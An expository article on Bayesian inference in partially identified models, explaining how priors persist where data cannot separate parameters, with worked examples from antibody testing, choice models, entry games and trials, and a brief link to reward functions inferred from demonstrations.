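# Bayesian inference in partially identified models: priors that data never overrule, and what they mean for learned rewards

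## When different parameters predict the same data

A statistical model links unknown quantities, called parameters, to observable data. In most textbook models, each value of the parameters predicts a different pattern of data, so a large enough sample singles out the true value. In other models, several values predict exactly the same pattern, and no sample, however large, can separate them. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over the parameters, called the prior, and revises it as data come in. It still produces an answer in these models, but part of that answer comes from the prior alone, and more data never change that part. Partially identified models are the middle case, in which unlimited data would exclude some values of the quantity of interest but leave more than one possible. Economists encounter them when analysing games or surveys with missing answers,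 and epidemiologists when relying on imperfect tests.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability φ, and suppose that ten tosses give seven heads. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, viewed as a function of the parameter; here it is proportional to φ⁷(1 − φ)³. The prior is the distribution that describes what the analyst believes about φ before the tosses, and the posterior is the distribution that describes it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

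p(φ | data) = p(data | φ) p(φ) / p(data)

The denominator does not depend on φ, so the posterior is the likelihood times the prior, rescaled to have total probability one.

Now let two analysts disagree. One spreads the prior evenly between 0 and 1. The other suspects a fair coin and chooses a prior that enters the posterior mean like 20 extra heads and 20 extra tails. After seven heads in ten tosses their posterior means are 0.67 and 0.54. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses they are 0.700 and 0.699, and the disagreement no longer matters. The logarithm of the likelihood is a sum with one term for each observation, so it grows with the sample size n, while the logarithm of the prior stays as it was. (A prior that gives the truth zero probability is beyond repair in any model.)

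Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, sketch the general version of this argument. As n increases, the log-likelihood curves down more steeply around its peak, the maximum likelihood estimate. The posterior becomes approximately normal around that point, and the influence of the prior vanishes. But the argument holds only if the likelihood falls away from its peak in every direction. Where the likelihood is flat, each new observation adds another flat term to the log-likelihood, so the data never outweigh the prior.

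### Identified, nonidentified, partially identified

Flat directions arise when different parameter values are observationally equivalent, meaning they imply the same probability distribution for the data. In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) call a function of the parameters identified if it takes the same value at any two observationally equivalent points. The whole model is identified if no two distinct points are equivalent.

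It helps to split the parameters in two. The identified parameter φ fixes the distribution of the data, and unlimited data reveal it exactly (econometricians call it the reduced-form parameter). The unidentified coordinate η distinguishes among the points that share a value of φ, so changing η while holding φ still leaves the distribution of the data as it was. The investigator usually wants neither of these for its own sake but some target θ, which may depend on both:

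θ = g(φ, η)

The identified set contains every value of θ compatible with a given φ, as η takes every value the model allows. If this set contains only one value, the target is identified, even when other features of the model are not. If it contains every value that was possible at the start, the target is nonidentified in the strongest sense. The target is partially identified when the set has more than one value but excludes some that were possible at the start.

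### The interval model

The simplest partially identified model comes from Moon and Schorfheide. Each observation is an unknown location plus noise,

Yᵢ = φ + Uᵢ,  i = 1, …, n

and the target lies somewhere in an interval that begins at that location:

φ ≤ θ ≤ φ + λ

The length λ is a known constant. The unidentified coordinate, η = θ − φ, is the target's distance from the lower end and can take any value from 0 to λ.

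A survey with missing answers has the same structure. Suppose that 50% of the people contacted answer yes, 30% answer no and 20% do not reply. The share of the population that would answer yes is at least 0.5, if everyone who did not reply would have said no, and at most 0.7, if they would all have said yes. So φ is 0.5, λ is 0.2 and θ lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Contacting ten times as many people, at the same response rate, would make the estimate of φ more precise, but the range of possible values for θ would still be 0.2 wide.

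The same holds in the interval model generally. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of the observations estimates φ with a standard error of 0.1 at n = 100 and 0.001 at n = 1,000,000. With unlimited data φ is known exactly, but the target could still be anywhere in the interval, because every position in it predicts the same observations. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) explains that, given infinitely many observations, a non-Bayesian reports the identified set, whereas a Bayesian reports a distribution over it, in which some values are more plausible than others.

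### A disease and an imperfect test

In early April 2020 a research team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the new coronavirus. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, came back positive. To get from there to the prevalence, the share of people who really had antibodies, one needs the accuracy of the test. Its sensitivity s is the probability that a person with antibodies tests positive, and its specificity c is the probability that a person without them tests negative. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, start from the standard formula. With θ for the prevalence and φ for the expected rate of positive tests, it reads

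φ = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c)

and, solved for the target,

θ = (φ + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Testing more people pins down φ. The pair (s, c) plays the part of η, and very different values of it fit the same 1.5%:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Prevalence that yields 1.5% positives |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 80% | 0% |
| 99.5% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 80% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 15% |

If we knew only that the test beats chance, the identified set for the prevalence would run from 0 to 100%. But 13 earlier studies had measured the specificity of such tests, and three had measured their sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter included these studies, allowed accuracy to vary from study to study, and put a prior on how much it varies. The 95% interval for the prevalence ran from 0 to 16% with a loose prior and from 0.1% to 2.1% with a tighter one, while the posterior median was 1.6% both times. Three sensitivity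 studies were too few to exclude a very poor test at the Santa Clara site, so the prior had to exclude one. More calibration studies would have helped because they are data about η, but sampling more residents would not have.

The original investigators, who also reweighted their sample to match the county's population, reported a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%. From that they derived an infection fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2%, far below the 0.5% to 1% estimated in areas with outbreaks. But Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data did not provide strong evidence of substantial prevalence.

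One can also state only a range for a test's accuracy, without putting a distribution on it. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, did this for tests of current infection, assuming a sensitivity between 0.7 and 0.95 and no false positives. If 1.5% of tests were positive, the prevalence among the people tested would then be between 1.6% and 2.1%, so it would be partially identified. Such ranges also need care. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari had instead assumed that the probability that a negative result is correct lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Stoye objected that this assumes at least a tenth of those who test negative are infected, so the lower bound on prevalence stays above zero even if every test comes back negative.

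A second imperfect test on the same people does not solve the problem by itself. In *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, Gustafson (2005) counts five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), but the joint results of two yes-or-no tests provide only three independent frequencies. Splitting the population into two groups with different prevalences gives six unknowns and six frequencies. The data then identify all six unknowns, provided that the tests are equally accurate in both groups and that their errors are independent given a person's true status. Estimating the unknowns uses all six frequencies, which leaves none to check the independence assumption.

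### Credible sets and confidence sets

The intervals that Gelman and Carpenter computed are credible sets. A 95% credible set holds 95% of the posterior probability, given the data and the prior. A 95% confidence set comes from a procedure whose sets would contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. The share of samples in which they contain it is the procedure's coverage.

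In large samples from a regular identified model, the same set can serve as both a credible set and a confidence set, so confusing the two often does no harm. In partially identified models they can differ, and a credible set can even lie strictly inside the identified set. Gustafson's simulations of the two-test problem illustrate how far coverage can drift. Each simulated study had 2,000 subjects, and the prior for every sensitivity and specificity was centred near 0.82. At one setting of the true values, the 80% credible intervals for prevalence contained the truth in all of 200 simulated studies. At another, where one test had a specificity of only 0.65, they contained it in 4%. The low coverage was not a computational error. Whether or not a model is identified, 80% credible intervals have 80% coverage on average if the true values are drawn from the analyst's prior, but that prior is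 itself in doubt.

### No difficulty, or no free lunch

The statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in passing in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach", a sentence that San Martín and González (2010) call famous in *Bayesian identifiability*. A longer passage, reproduced in Gustafson's *Concluding Thoughts*, opens with nearly the same words and adds that if a parameter is absent from the likelihood, the data don't change its distribution given the other parameters. Its overall distribution can still change if the prior links it to the other parameters, because the data change beliefs about those.

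According to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, statisticians debated at length whether identification concerned the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. In 1974, Joseph Kadane argued that it concerned the likelihood, so whether a model is identified does not depend on whether the person analysing it is a Bayesian. Moon and Schorfheide base their own results on an insight they trace to the same work, that data revise beliefs about φ but leave the distribution of θ given φ unchanged.

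The best-known reply to Lindley's optimism is *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998), by the econometrician Dale Poirier. Poirier agreed that a Bayesian can always analyse a nonidentified model if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is one. But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior, however much data the analyst collects. In the interval model, η is such a quantity whenever the prior treats it as independent of φ. With an improper prior, such as one spread evenly over the whole real line, the likelihood may not constrain the flat direction, and the posterior may not be a probability distribution.

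Lindley and Poirier do not contradict each other. Lindley is right that the posterior exists and obeys the usual rules, but that does not make it informative, though some later writers came close to saying it does. San Martín and González quote a 2000 paper in which Lynn Eberly and Bradley Carlin call identifiability "in some sense" a non-issue, since proper priors give proper posteriors and every parameter can therefore be "well estimated". The Santa Clara interval of 0 to 16% came from a proper posterior, yet few epidemiologists would call the prevalence well estimated.

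Inferring what someone wants from their choices raises the same problem, because different wants can lead to the same choices, and observing more of those choices does not separate them. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (Tamer and Walker, 2026) describes how economists who infer payoffs from decisions often obtain only a set of possible payoffs. A reward function that a program infers from human demonstrations is also a payoff inferred from decisions.

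## Why the data leave part of the prior unchanged

Data change beliefs about φ but not beliefs about θ given φ. This result, on which Moon and Schorfheide build, follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines and holds for any sample size.

### The updating rule

Split the joint prior into a prior for φ and a conditional prior for η given φ:

p(φ, η) = p(φ) p(η | φ)

Every joint distribution splits this way, so this step assumes nothing. The assumption concerns the likelihood. Since φ fixes the distribution of the data, p(data | φ, η) is simply p(data | φ), and Bayes' rule gives

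p(φ, η | data) = p(data | φ) p(φ) p(η | φ) / p(data)

Now integrate both sides over η. The factor p(η | φ) integrates to one and drops out:

p(φ | data) = p(data | φ) p(φ) / p(data)

An analyst who had never heard of η would compute the same posterior for φ. Dividing the joint posterior by it leaves

p(η | φ, data) = p(η | φ)

The likelihood has cancelled, so the conditional prior is also the conditional posterior. The target θ = g(φ, η) has no other source of variation once φ is fixed, so its distribution given φ stays the same too. Its posterior is the conditional prior averaged over the posterior of φ:

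p(θ | data) = ∫ p(θ | φ) p(φ | data) dφ

Florens and Simoni use this formula for simulation. They use the data to draw φ from its posterior, then draw θ from its conditional prior given that φ, without using the data again.

The rule can also be stated as conditional independence: given φ, the data and η are independent. San Martín and González start from there and derive, for any function c of the parameters,

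E(c | data) = E[ E(c | φ) | data ]

The prior alone determines the inner expectation as a function of φ. The data affect only the outer expectation, by changing how much weight each φ gets. San Martín and González conclude that an analyst who reports a posterior for an unidentified parameter has updated only the identified parameter, and should warn readers of this.

Their smallest example has three parameter values and an observation that is either yes or no. The probability of a yes is 1/2 under a₁ and 1/3 under both a₂ and a₃. Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A yes changes them to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16, and a no to 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. All three probabilities change, but a₂ remains one and a half times as probable as a₃. If a₃ is the true value, a long series of observations will rule out a₁ and leave a₂ with probability 0.6 and a₃ with 0.4, so the wrong value will remain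 more probable however many more observations are made.

San Martín and González advise merging a₂ and a₃ into one value instead of calculating a separate probability for each. That is sensible if nothing depends on the difference. But Florens and Simoni note that people often include more parameters than the data can identify because the quantity they care about is one of the extra ones. If a treatment helps under a₂ and harms under a₃, the doctor needs to distinguish between the two values, and merging them makes that impossible. The doctor can still use the 3-to-2 ratio if it is based on something other than habit.

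### Coordinates in which φ and η separate

Few models come with their parameters already separated into φ and η. Investigators prefer to think and state their priors in terms of sensitivities, payoffs or causal effects, each of which may mix the two. Gustafson therefore recommends a change of variables, which he calls a transparent parameterization. Gustafson (2011) gives two conditions for it in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*. The data must be independent of η given φ, and the model for the data given φ must be regular enough that the error in estimating φ shrinks like 1/√n.

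We can find such coordinates by writing out the probability distribution of the data. The numbers that determine it are φ, and η consists of just enough further quantities to recover all the original parameters. The prior density in the new coordinates is the original density multiplied by a Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the change of variables stretches or squeezes volume. Dividing the result by the marginal density of φ gives p(η | φ), the part of the prior that data never change.

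For two imperfect tests on the same people, φ consists of three frequencies: both tests positive, only the first positive, and only the second positive. Gustafson completes the coordinates by taking η to be the prevalence and the first test's sensitivity. He could have chosen from the other sensitivity and the specificities instead, since a different η expresses the same joint prior and gives the same posterior for every target. The formula for p(η | φ) is unwieldy even in this small model, and he evaluates it numerically.

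Sometimes the change of variables only requires sorting the parameters into those that determine the distribution of the data and those that don't. Gustafson considers a randomised trial in which some people never take the treatment, some always take it, and the rest follow their assignment. Six of the model's eight parameters determine the distribution of the data. The other two are the average outcome that never-takers would have had with the treatment and the average outcome that always-takers would have had without it. Nobody observes either average, so under a uniform prior that treats both as independent of everything else, they stay uniform between 0 and 1 however many people enrol. The average effect of the treatment in the whole population depends on both. If 30% of people belong to these two groups, unlimited data still leave a range of possible effects 0.3 wide.

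A hidden variable leads to the same separation. *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* (2010) uses four observed counts from two yes-or-no variables, but its model has eight parameters because a third variable went unrecorded. φ consists of the expected values of the four counts, and η consists of the coefficients that predict the hidden variable from the observed ones. The prior on the intercept, one of these coefficients, corresponds to a probability of about 10%, with 95% limits of 5% and 20%, and carries about as much information as 25 trials of a yes-or-no event. A few thousand subjects would outweigh a prior that weak in an identified model, but in this one even a million would leave it unchanged, given the expected counts.

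More recently, Zheng, D'Amour and Franks used a transparent parameterization to study the effects of several treatments at once when unobserved factors influence both treatment and outcome. They warn that results here can be highly sensitive to the prior and the parameterization, often in surprising ways, and they aim to separate the conclusions that come from the prior alone.

### Two options and one difference

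A model of repeated choice between two options has the same structure. Suppose the options are worth r₁ and r₂ to a person, who picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d = r₁ − r₂. Adding 10 to both values leaves d unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. The identified parameter is therefore d, and the average m = (r₁ + r₂)/2 can serve as the unidentified coordinate. The original values are r₁ = m + d/2 and r₂ = m − d/2.

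Let r₁ and r₂ have independent N(0, 1) priors, where the second number is the variance. Then d = r₁ − r₂ is N(0, 2) and m = (r₁ + r₂)/2 is N(0, 0.5). Their covariance is half the difference between the two prior variances, which is zero. Since d and m are jointly normal, they are independent. Suppose the person picks the first option 73% of the time over a very long run, which establishes that d = 1. The posterior of r₁ is then N(0.5, 0.5). Its mean has risen and its variance has halved only because d is now known; the distribution of m is still N(0, 0.5). Further choices will not change the posterior of r₁. If the true values were 10 and 9, the person would choose with the same frequencies, but the true r₁ would be more than 13 posterior standard deviations above the estimate.

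If r₁ instead has a prior variance of 4 and r₂ still has a variance of 1, the covariance of m and d is 1.5, so they are no longer independent. By the standard formula for jointly normal variables, m given d has mean (1.5/5)d = 0.3d and variance 1.25 − 1.5²/5 = 0.8.

| | Prior variances 1 and 1 | Prior variances 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| m before any data | N(0, 0.5) | N(0, 1.25) |
| m given d, before any data | N(0, 0.5) | N(0.3d, 0.8) |
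| m once d = 1 is established | N(0, 0.5) | N(0.3, 0.8) |
| r₁ once d = 1 is established | N(0.5, 0.5) | N(0.8, 0.8) |
| r₂ once d = 1 is established | N(−0.5, 0.5) | N(−0.2, 0.8) |

With unequal variances, the mean of m rises from 0 to 0.3 and its variance falls from 1.25 to 0.8. This apparent learning about the average value of the options comes from the conditional prior in the second row, which the data leave unchanged. The data supply only the value of d to put into it. The mean rises because this analyst was less sure about r₁ than about r₂, so a gap of 1 is more likely to reflect a high r₁ than a low r₂. An analyst with the variances reversed would move the mean of m to −0.3 on the same evidence, and more data would never bring the two estimates closer.

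Regression models can have this structure by accident. *Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the manual for the Bayesian programming language Stan, describes a model with two intercepts where one would do, so that only their sum affects the data. Without a prior, the posterior has a ridge that runs to infinity in both directions. Standard normal priors on the intercepts make the posterior proper, and the software then runs without reporting a problem. But by the updating rule, the difference between the intercepts keeps its N(0, 2) prior.

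### Direct and indirect learning

Gustafson calls what happened to m indirect learning. Direct learning is the revision of φ by the likelihood. Indirect learning is the change in the marginal distribution of η that follows from it, because the posterior

p(η | data) = ∫ p(η | φ) p(φ | data) dφ

puts new weights on conditional distributions that stay the same. If p(η | φ) is the same for every φ, the new weights make no difference and the marginal posterior of η equals its prior. Otherwise it will generally move.

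In the example with unequal variances, the data changed beliefs about η because the prior correlated η with φ. Data can also change beliefs about η because φ limits the values that η can take. In Santa Clara, 1.5% of tests were positive. If that had been the exact long-run rate, and if infected people were more likely to test positive than uninfected people, the false positive rate could not have exceeded 1.5%, so the specificity would have been at least 98.5%. An analyst who began with a uniform prior on specificity from 50% to 100% would have learned a good deal about it, even though specificity and sensitivity together made up the unidentified coordinate η.

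Gustafson concedes that indirect learning looks subjective because it depends on the conditional prior, but adds that a limit on the range is part of the problem itself. In his 2011 analysis of a single imperfect test, the investigator sets lower bounds on sensitivity and specificity and uses uniform priors for everything else. If the bounds are 80% and 90% and the long-run rate of positive tests is 30%, the prevalence must lie between 22% and 37.5%, whereas without the bounds it could be anything from 0 to 100%. Anyone who accepts the two bounds must accept this range, whatever the shape of their prior. But the shape still affects how probability is spread within that range, and further testing will not remove this effect.

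A posterior can therefore differ from its prior even when the data do not identify the parameter. Koop, Pesaran and Smith (2011) make this point in *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, about the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models that macroeconomists use to explain output, inflation and interest rates together. Researchers in that field commonly compare each parameter's prior and posterior, and read a clear difference as a sign that the data were informative. Koop and colleagues point out that an unidentified parameter is sure to keep its prior only if the prior makes it independent of the identified parameters and every value of it is possible alongside every value of theirs. Macroeconomic models often fail the second condition, because requiring the economy to have a single stable solution restricts the parameters jointly. By the usual comparison, the fall in the variance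 of m from 1.25 to 0.8 would count as evidence that choices identify m.

A better comparison, proposed on the basis of a result of Poirier's, is between the marginal posterior of the parameter whose identification is in doubt and its conditional prior averaged over the posterior of φ. If the parameter is unidentified, the two distributions must agree up to simulation error, so any larger gap means that the data inform the parameter directly. For m, both distributions are N(0.3, 0.8).

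The check requires everything in φ to be identified, as Koop and colleagues admit, so the analyst must already know a good deal about the model's identification. The Phillips curve, for example, links inflation to its past, its expected future and the state of the economy. In one version, the data determine two coefficients that depend on three unknown structural parameters. If the analyst tests one of these parameters by using the other two as φ, the comparison is invalid because those two are not identified either. The analyst has to use the two coefficients instead. Koop and colleagues also suggest a check that avoids this difficulty, in which the analyst simulates ever longer data sets and sees whether the precision of the posterior grows in proportion to n.

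### A quantity that never moves

With prior variances of 4 and 1, the choices shifted the distributions of r₁, r₂ and m. But as Poirier points out, some quantity always keeps its prior marginal distribution, no matter how the parameters depend on each other in the prior.

In the example, one such quantity is m − 0.3d, which equals 0.2r₁ + 0.8r₂. Its prior distribution is N(0, 0.8). Given d, m is distributed as N(0.3d, 0.8), so m − 0.3d is N(0, 0.8) for every value of d, and no evidence about d can change its distribution. If r₁ and r₂ have equal prior variances, the corresponding quantity is m.

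The construction extends to any single coordinate η with a continuous conditional prior. Let F(η | φ) be the conditional prior probability of a value no greater than η, and define

u = F(η | φ)

This is the rank of the true η among the values that the prior allowed for that φ. A continuous variable put through its own distribution function is always uniform between 0 and 1, so u is uniform given any φ. Averaging a uniform distribution over the posterior of φ gives a uniform distribution again. In the interval model with a uniform conditional prior, u is the target's relative position between the two ends. (Continuity matters. In the example with values a₁, a₂ and a₃, only a constant keeps its marginal distribution, and what survives is the ratio of 3 to 2.)

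The data therefore always leave some quantity unchanged, and the prior determines which one. Making r₁ more uncertain changed this quantity from an even average of the two values to one that gives r₂ four times the weight of r₁. Whether this matters depends on the target. Someone who only wants to predict the next choice between the two options needs d and can ignore the unchanged quantity.

### Two claims that seem to break the rule

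Florens and Simoni state the updating rule in their introduction, but they also make two claims that appear to contradict it. They say that a prior can make a nonidentified parameter identified in the Bayesian sense, and that integrating out the identified parameter lets the data inform the nonidentified one. Since they state the rule themselves, the apparent conflict must come from how they use the terms.

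Florens and Simoni define Bayesian identification in the usual way, except that they disregard parameter values to which the prior gives probability zero. In their simplest example, an observation is normal with mean θ₁ + θ₂, and the prior puts all its probability on the line θ₁ = θ₂. If the sum is 3, each parameter must be 1.5. The data still don't change the prior conditional on the sum, which already put all its probability on a single point. Florens and Simoni call this identification artificial. They say the same of a prior that places a partially identified target at the midpoint of its identified set. In the survey with missing answers, such a prior implies that exactly 60% of the population would say yes.

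A confident prior does not make an unidentified parameter identified. San Martín and González consider observations that are normal with mean |a|, so the data never reveal the sign of a. If the prior makes a positive value 99 times as probable as the negative value of the same size, those odds stay at 99 to 1 however many observations are collected. The sign becomes identified only if the prior rules out positive or negative values completely, which they describe as introducing "dogmatic constraints".

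Florens and Simoni's more interesting cases involve no dogma about η itself. Imagine many people, each with a personal value φᵢ that the data identify, and suppose that these values are scattered around a common centre η:

φᵢ | η ~ N(η, 1),  η ~ N(0, 1)

Given the φᵢ, the data do not depend on η. If we know φᵢ exactly for N people, the conditional prior of η is normal with variance 1/(N + 1), which is 0.5 for one person and 0.01 for 99. With infinitely many people, the average of the φᵢ equals η with probability one, so the conditional prior is a single point. This makes η identified in the Bayesian sense, although its own prior was spread over the whole line.

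Again the data have not revised p(η | φ), which was a point mass in the infinite model from the start. The inferred value of η depends on the assumption that the φᵢ are centred on η. An analyst who assumed they were centred on η + 5 would infer a value of η exactly 5 lower, with equal certainty and an equally good fit. Florens and Simoni observe that, outside Bayesian statistics, the distribution of the φᵢ around η counts as part of the model that generates the data. The likelihood then contains η, so statisticians would not call η unidentified.

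The claim about integrating out φ concerns the same model with a single person. Integrating over φ turns the likelihood into

p(data | η) = ∫ p(data | φ) p(φ | η) dφ

which does depend on η, so Bayes' rule can update η directly. If the data establish that φ = 2, the distribution of η moves from N(0, 1) to N(1, 0.5), and stays there. This is indirect learning computed in another order. It requires p(φ | η) to vary with η, which means that the prior must tie the two together. If it makes them independent, η drops out of the integral and the data have no effect on it.

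The two-option example confirms that the order makes no difference. With prior variances of 4 and 1, d given m is N(1.2m, 3.2). Observing d = 1 therefore gives a likelihood for m with precision 0.45, and the N(0, 1.25) prior for m has precision 0.8. These add up to 1.25, so the posterior variance is 0.8 and the posterior mean is 0.3, the same as before.

Whether a parameter is identified therefore depends on the likelihood, and integrating out other parameters can destroy identification as well as create it. In an example from San Martín and González, each observation is a pair of measurements with means tᵢ and αtᵢ, where tᵢ is specific to each person and α is the same for everyone. While the tᵢ remain in the model, α and the covariance matrix of the errors are identified. Integrating out the tᵢ under a standard normal prior leaves only two variances and a covariance to determine four unknowns,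 so α and the error covariance matrix are no longer identified.

Florens and Simoni prove that if unlimited data reveal φ exactly, the posterior mean of any parameter, identified or not, converges to its prior mean given φ.

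## What the posterior converges to

The posterior mean is not the only feature with a limit. The whole posterior distribution of the target settles down, and the updating rule gives its final form. That rule averages the conditional prior over the posterior of φ, which shrinks to a point at the true value, φ₀, as n grows. Only one conditional distribution is then left in the average:

p(θ | data) → p(θ | φ₀)

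The right-hand side is the limiting posterior. It belongs to a family of conditional priors that the analyst chose before seeing any data, and the data only determine which member applies. The limiting posterior assigns no probability outside the identified set, because no value there is compatible with φ₀.

In the interval model we can follow the approach to the limit exactly. Suppose the noise is standard normal, the prior for φ is flat, and θ is uniform between φ and φ + λ. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Supplement to Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derive the posterior density

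p(θ | data) = (1/λ) [Ψ(√n(θ − φ̂)) − Ψ(√n(θ − φ̂ − λ))]

where φ̂ is the average of the observations and Ψ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In a small sample this is a smooth hump with its peak in the middle of the estimated interval. With more data the sides steepen and the top flattens, until the density is close to 1/λ inside the interval and close to zero outside. If λ = 1, the posterior probability outside the estimated interval is about 8% at n = 100 and 0.8% at n = 10,000. But the posterior standard deviation falls only from 0.306 to 0.289, and it will never fall noticeably further.

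### The size of the error, and when the approximation fails

Moon and Schorfheide prove a general version in their 2009 working paper. Let H(φ) be the conditional prior probability, given φ, that the target lies in some set T. By the updating rule, the posterior probability of T is the average of H over the posterior of φ. Their Theorem 1 replaces the posterior of φ with a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate φ̂, and shows that this changes the average of any bounded function by at most a constant divided by √n. Corollary 1 simplifies further and evaluates H at the estimate alone:

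| P(θ ∈ T | data) − H(φ̂) | ≤ M/√n

Here M is a constant that may depend on T. The theorem lets one approximate the posterior of the target by estimating φ and inserting the estimate into the conditional prior. It requires φ to have finitely many components, φ̂ to converge to a true value in the interior of the parameter space, the likelihood to be smooth, and the prior density of φ to be smooth and positive near the truth. This rate appears in the interval model, where a hundred times as much data cuts the error from 8% to 0.8%.

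The simplification in Corollary 1 also requires H to be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in φ changes H by at most a fixed multiple of that change. In the interval model the multiple is 1/λ, so the condition holds for every positive λ, though the approximation is poor when λ is small compared with 1/√n. The condition fails at λ = 0, because θ then equals φ and the conditional prior probability that θ is at most some point drops from one to zero as φ rises past that point. If the point is φ̂, H(φ̂) is one, but the posterior probability is about one half however large the sample. Averaging H over the normal distribution still gives the right answer.

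The condition also fails, even with a positive λ, if the analyst asks about θ and η jointly. Given φ, the pair lies on the line segment where θ − η = φ. The conditional prior at φ̂ puts probability one on the segment for φ̂, but the posterior gives that segment probability zero at every sample size, because it spreads over parallel segments on either side. As the sample grows, the posterior concentrates on segments ever closer to that one, so it still approaches its limit in the ordinary sense, and only the probabilities of such thin sets fail to match.

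The 2012 version of the theorem covers all sets T at once. If the conditional prior changes smoothly near φ₀, the total area between the target's posterior density and its conditional prior density tends to zero, whether the conditional prior is evaluated at φ̂ or φ₀.

### Two firms and a contested market

Moon and Schorfheide illustrate the theory with a game economists use to study competition. Two firms decide whether to enter each of n similar markets. Firm 1 earns β₁ + ε₁ if it enters alone and β₁ − γ₁ + ε₁ if both enter, so competition lowers its profit by γ₁. Firm 2's profits have the same form. The ε terms are standard normal shocks that the firms know and the researcher does not. In each market, neither firm could earn more by changing only its own decision.

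In some markets either firm could make money alone, but neither could if both entered. One firm will enter such a market, but the model doesn't determine which. The researcher therefore needs the probability that it is Firm 1, as a fifth parameter alongside the four in the profit formulas. The data consist of how often neither firm enters, only Firm 1 does, only Firm 2 does, or both do. These four frequencies add up to one, so φ has three free components for five unknowns.

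We can trace the identified set by fixing β₁ and γ₁ and solving for the other three parameters. The frequency of no entry gives β₂, the frequency of double entry gives γ₂, and the frequency of Firm 1 entering alone gives the fifth parameter. The combination belongs to the set if the fifth parameter lies between zero and one. The first column below lists the values that Moon and Schorfheide used to simulate data, and the second lists another solution of the same equations.

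| | Values behind the data | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| γ₁ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| β₂ | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| γ₂ | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Probability that Firm 1 gets a contested market | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Both columns predict no entry in 7% of markets, Firm 1 alone in 48%, Firm 2 alone in 33% and both firms in 12%. In the second column Firm 1 wins fewer of the contested markets, so its many monopolies have to come from higher profits. A researcher's belief about contested markets therefore affects the estimate of profits, and the entry data can correct that belief only by ruling out some combinations.

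Moon and Schorfheide gave the profit parameters wide normal priors, with a standard deviation of 4 before they restricted γ₁ and γ₂ to positive values. They tried three priors for the fifth parameter, with means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. With 50 markets, the choice of prior did not visibly change the posterior of φ. It affected the posteriors of the profit parameters somewhat, but less than uncertainty about φ did. With 1,000 markets, the posterior draws of β₁ and γ₁ clustered around the identified set, as the theory predicts.

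The posteriors converge to the conditional priors at the true φ, which shift with the prior for the fifth parameter. The choice of prior appears to make only a modest difference at n = 50 because sampling error hides its effect, but with unlimited data it is the only source of difference left. A researcher who tests sensitivity to the prior on a small sample could easily conclude that the prior hardly matters. In the published paper, Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior together with any credible set.

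### Two averages that a trial never reveals

The limiting posterior can be worked out by hand for the randomised trial with imperfect compliance, which Gustafson put into transparent coordinates. Outcomes are 0 or 1, and the target θ is again the average effect in the whole population. The share of never-takers is w₁, the share of always-takers is w₂, and everyone else is a complier.

In the control arm, the people who take the treatment anyway are always-takers, so the trial reveals w₂ and their average outcome with treatment. In the treatment arm, those who refuse are never-takers, which reveals w₁ and their average outcome without treatment. Everyone else in an arm is either a complier or a member of one of these groups. Randomisation makes each group equally common in both arms, so subtraction gives the compliers' average outcomes with and without treatment. That leaves the two averages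 that nobody observes, η₁ for never-takers with the treatment and η₂ for always-takers without it. Collecting everything the trial reveals into a constant K gives

θ = K + w₁η₁ − w₂η₂

Since η₁ and η₂ lie between 0 and 1, the identified set runs from K − w₂ to K + w₁.

Gustafson's prior makes η₁ and η₂ independent and uniform, so the limiting posterior is the distribution of a sum of two independent uniform variables, one with width w₁ and the other with width w₂. Its density is a trapezoid. The density falls to zero at each end of the set, because both unknown averages must take extreme values there. It is flat in the middle, over a width of |w₁ − w₂|, because every value of the narrower variable can be paired with a value of the wider one that gives the same sum. The height of the flat top is one over the larger share. Gustafson notes that the trapezoid becomes a triangle if the two shares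 are equal and a rectangle if one of them is zero.

The endpoints of the identified set don't determine this shape. Gustafson compares two populations in which 60% of people are compliers and the identified set for θ runs from 0.3 to 0.7:

| | 35% never-takers, 5% always-takers | 25% never-takers, 15% always-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat part of the density | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Height of the flat part | 2.9 | 4.0 |
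| Limiting probability that θ exceeds 0.6 | 21% | 13% |

The two populations have the same identified set, but their posteriors differ. Two unknowns of similar weight are more likely to offset each other than one dominant unknown is to fall near the middle of its range.

This difference depends on η₁ and η₂ being independent, which no trial of this design can test. Suppose instead that the treatment tends to work equally well in both groups, so that a high η₁ goes with a low η₂. In the extreme case η₂ = 1 − η₁, each average is still uniform, but θ = K − w₂ + (w₁ + w₂)η₁. The limit is now uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 in both populations. The trial reveals w₁ and w₂, but the conditional prior determines whether they give any information about θ beyond the endpoints.

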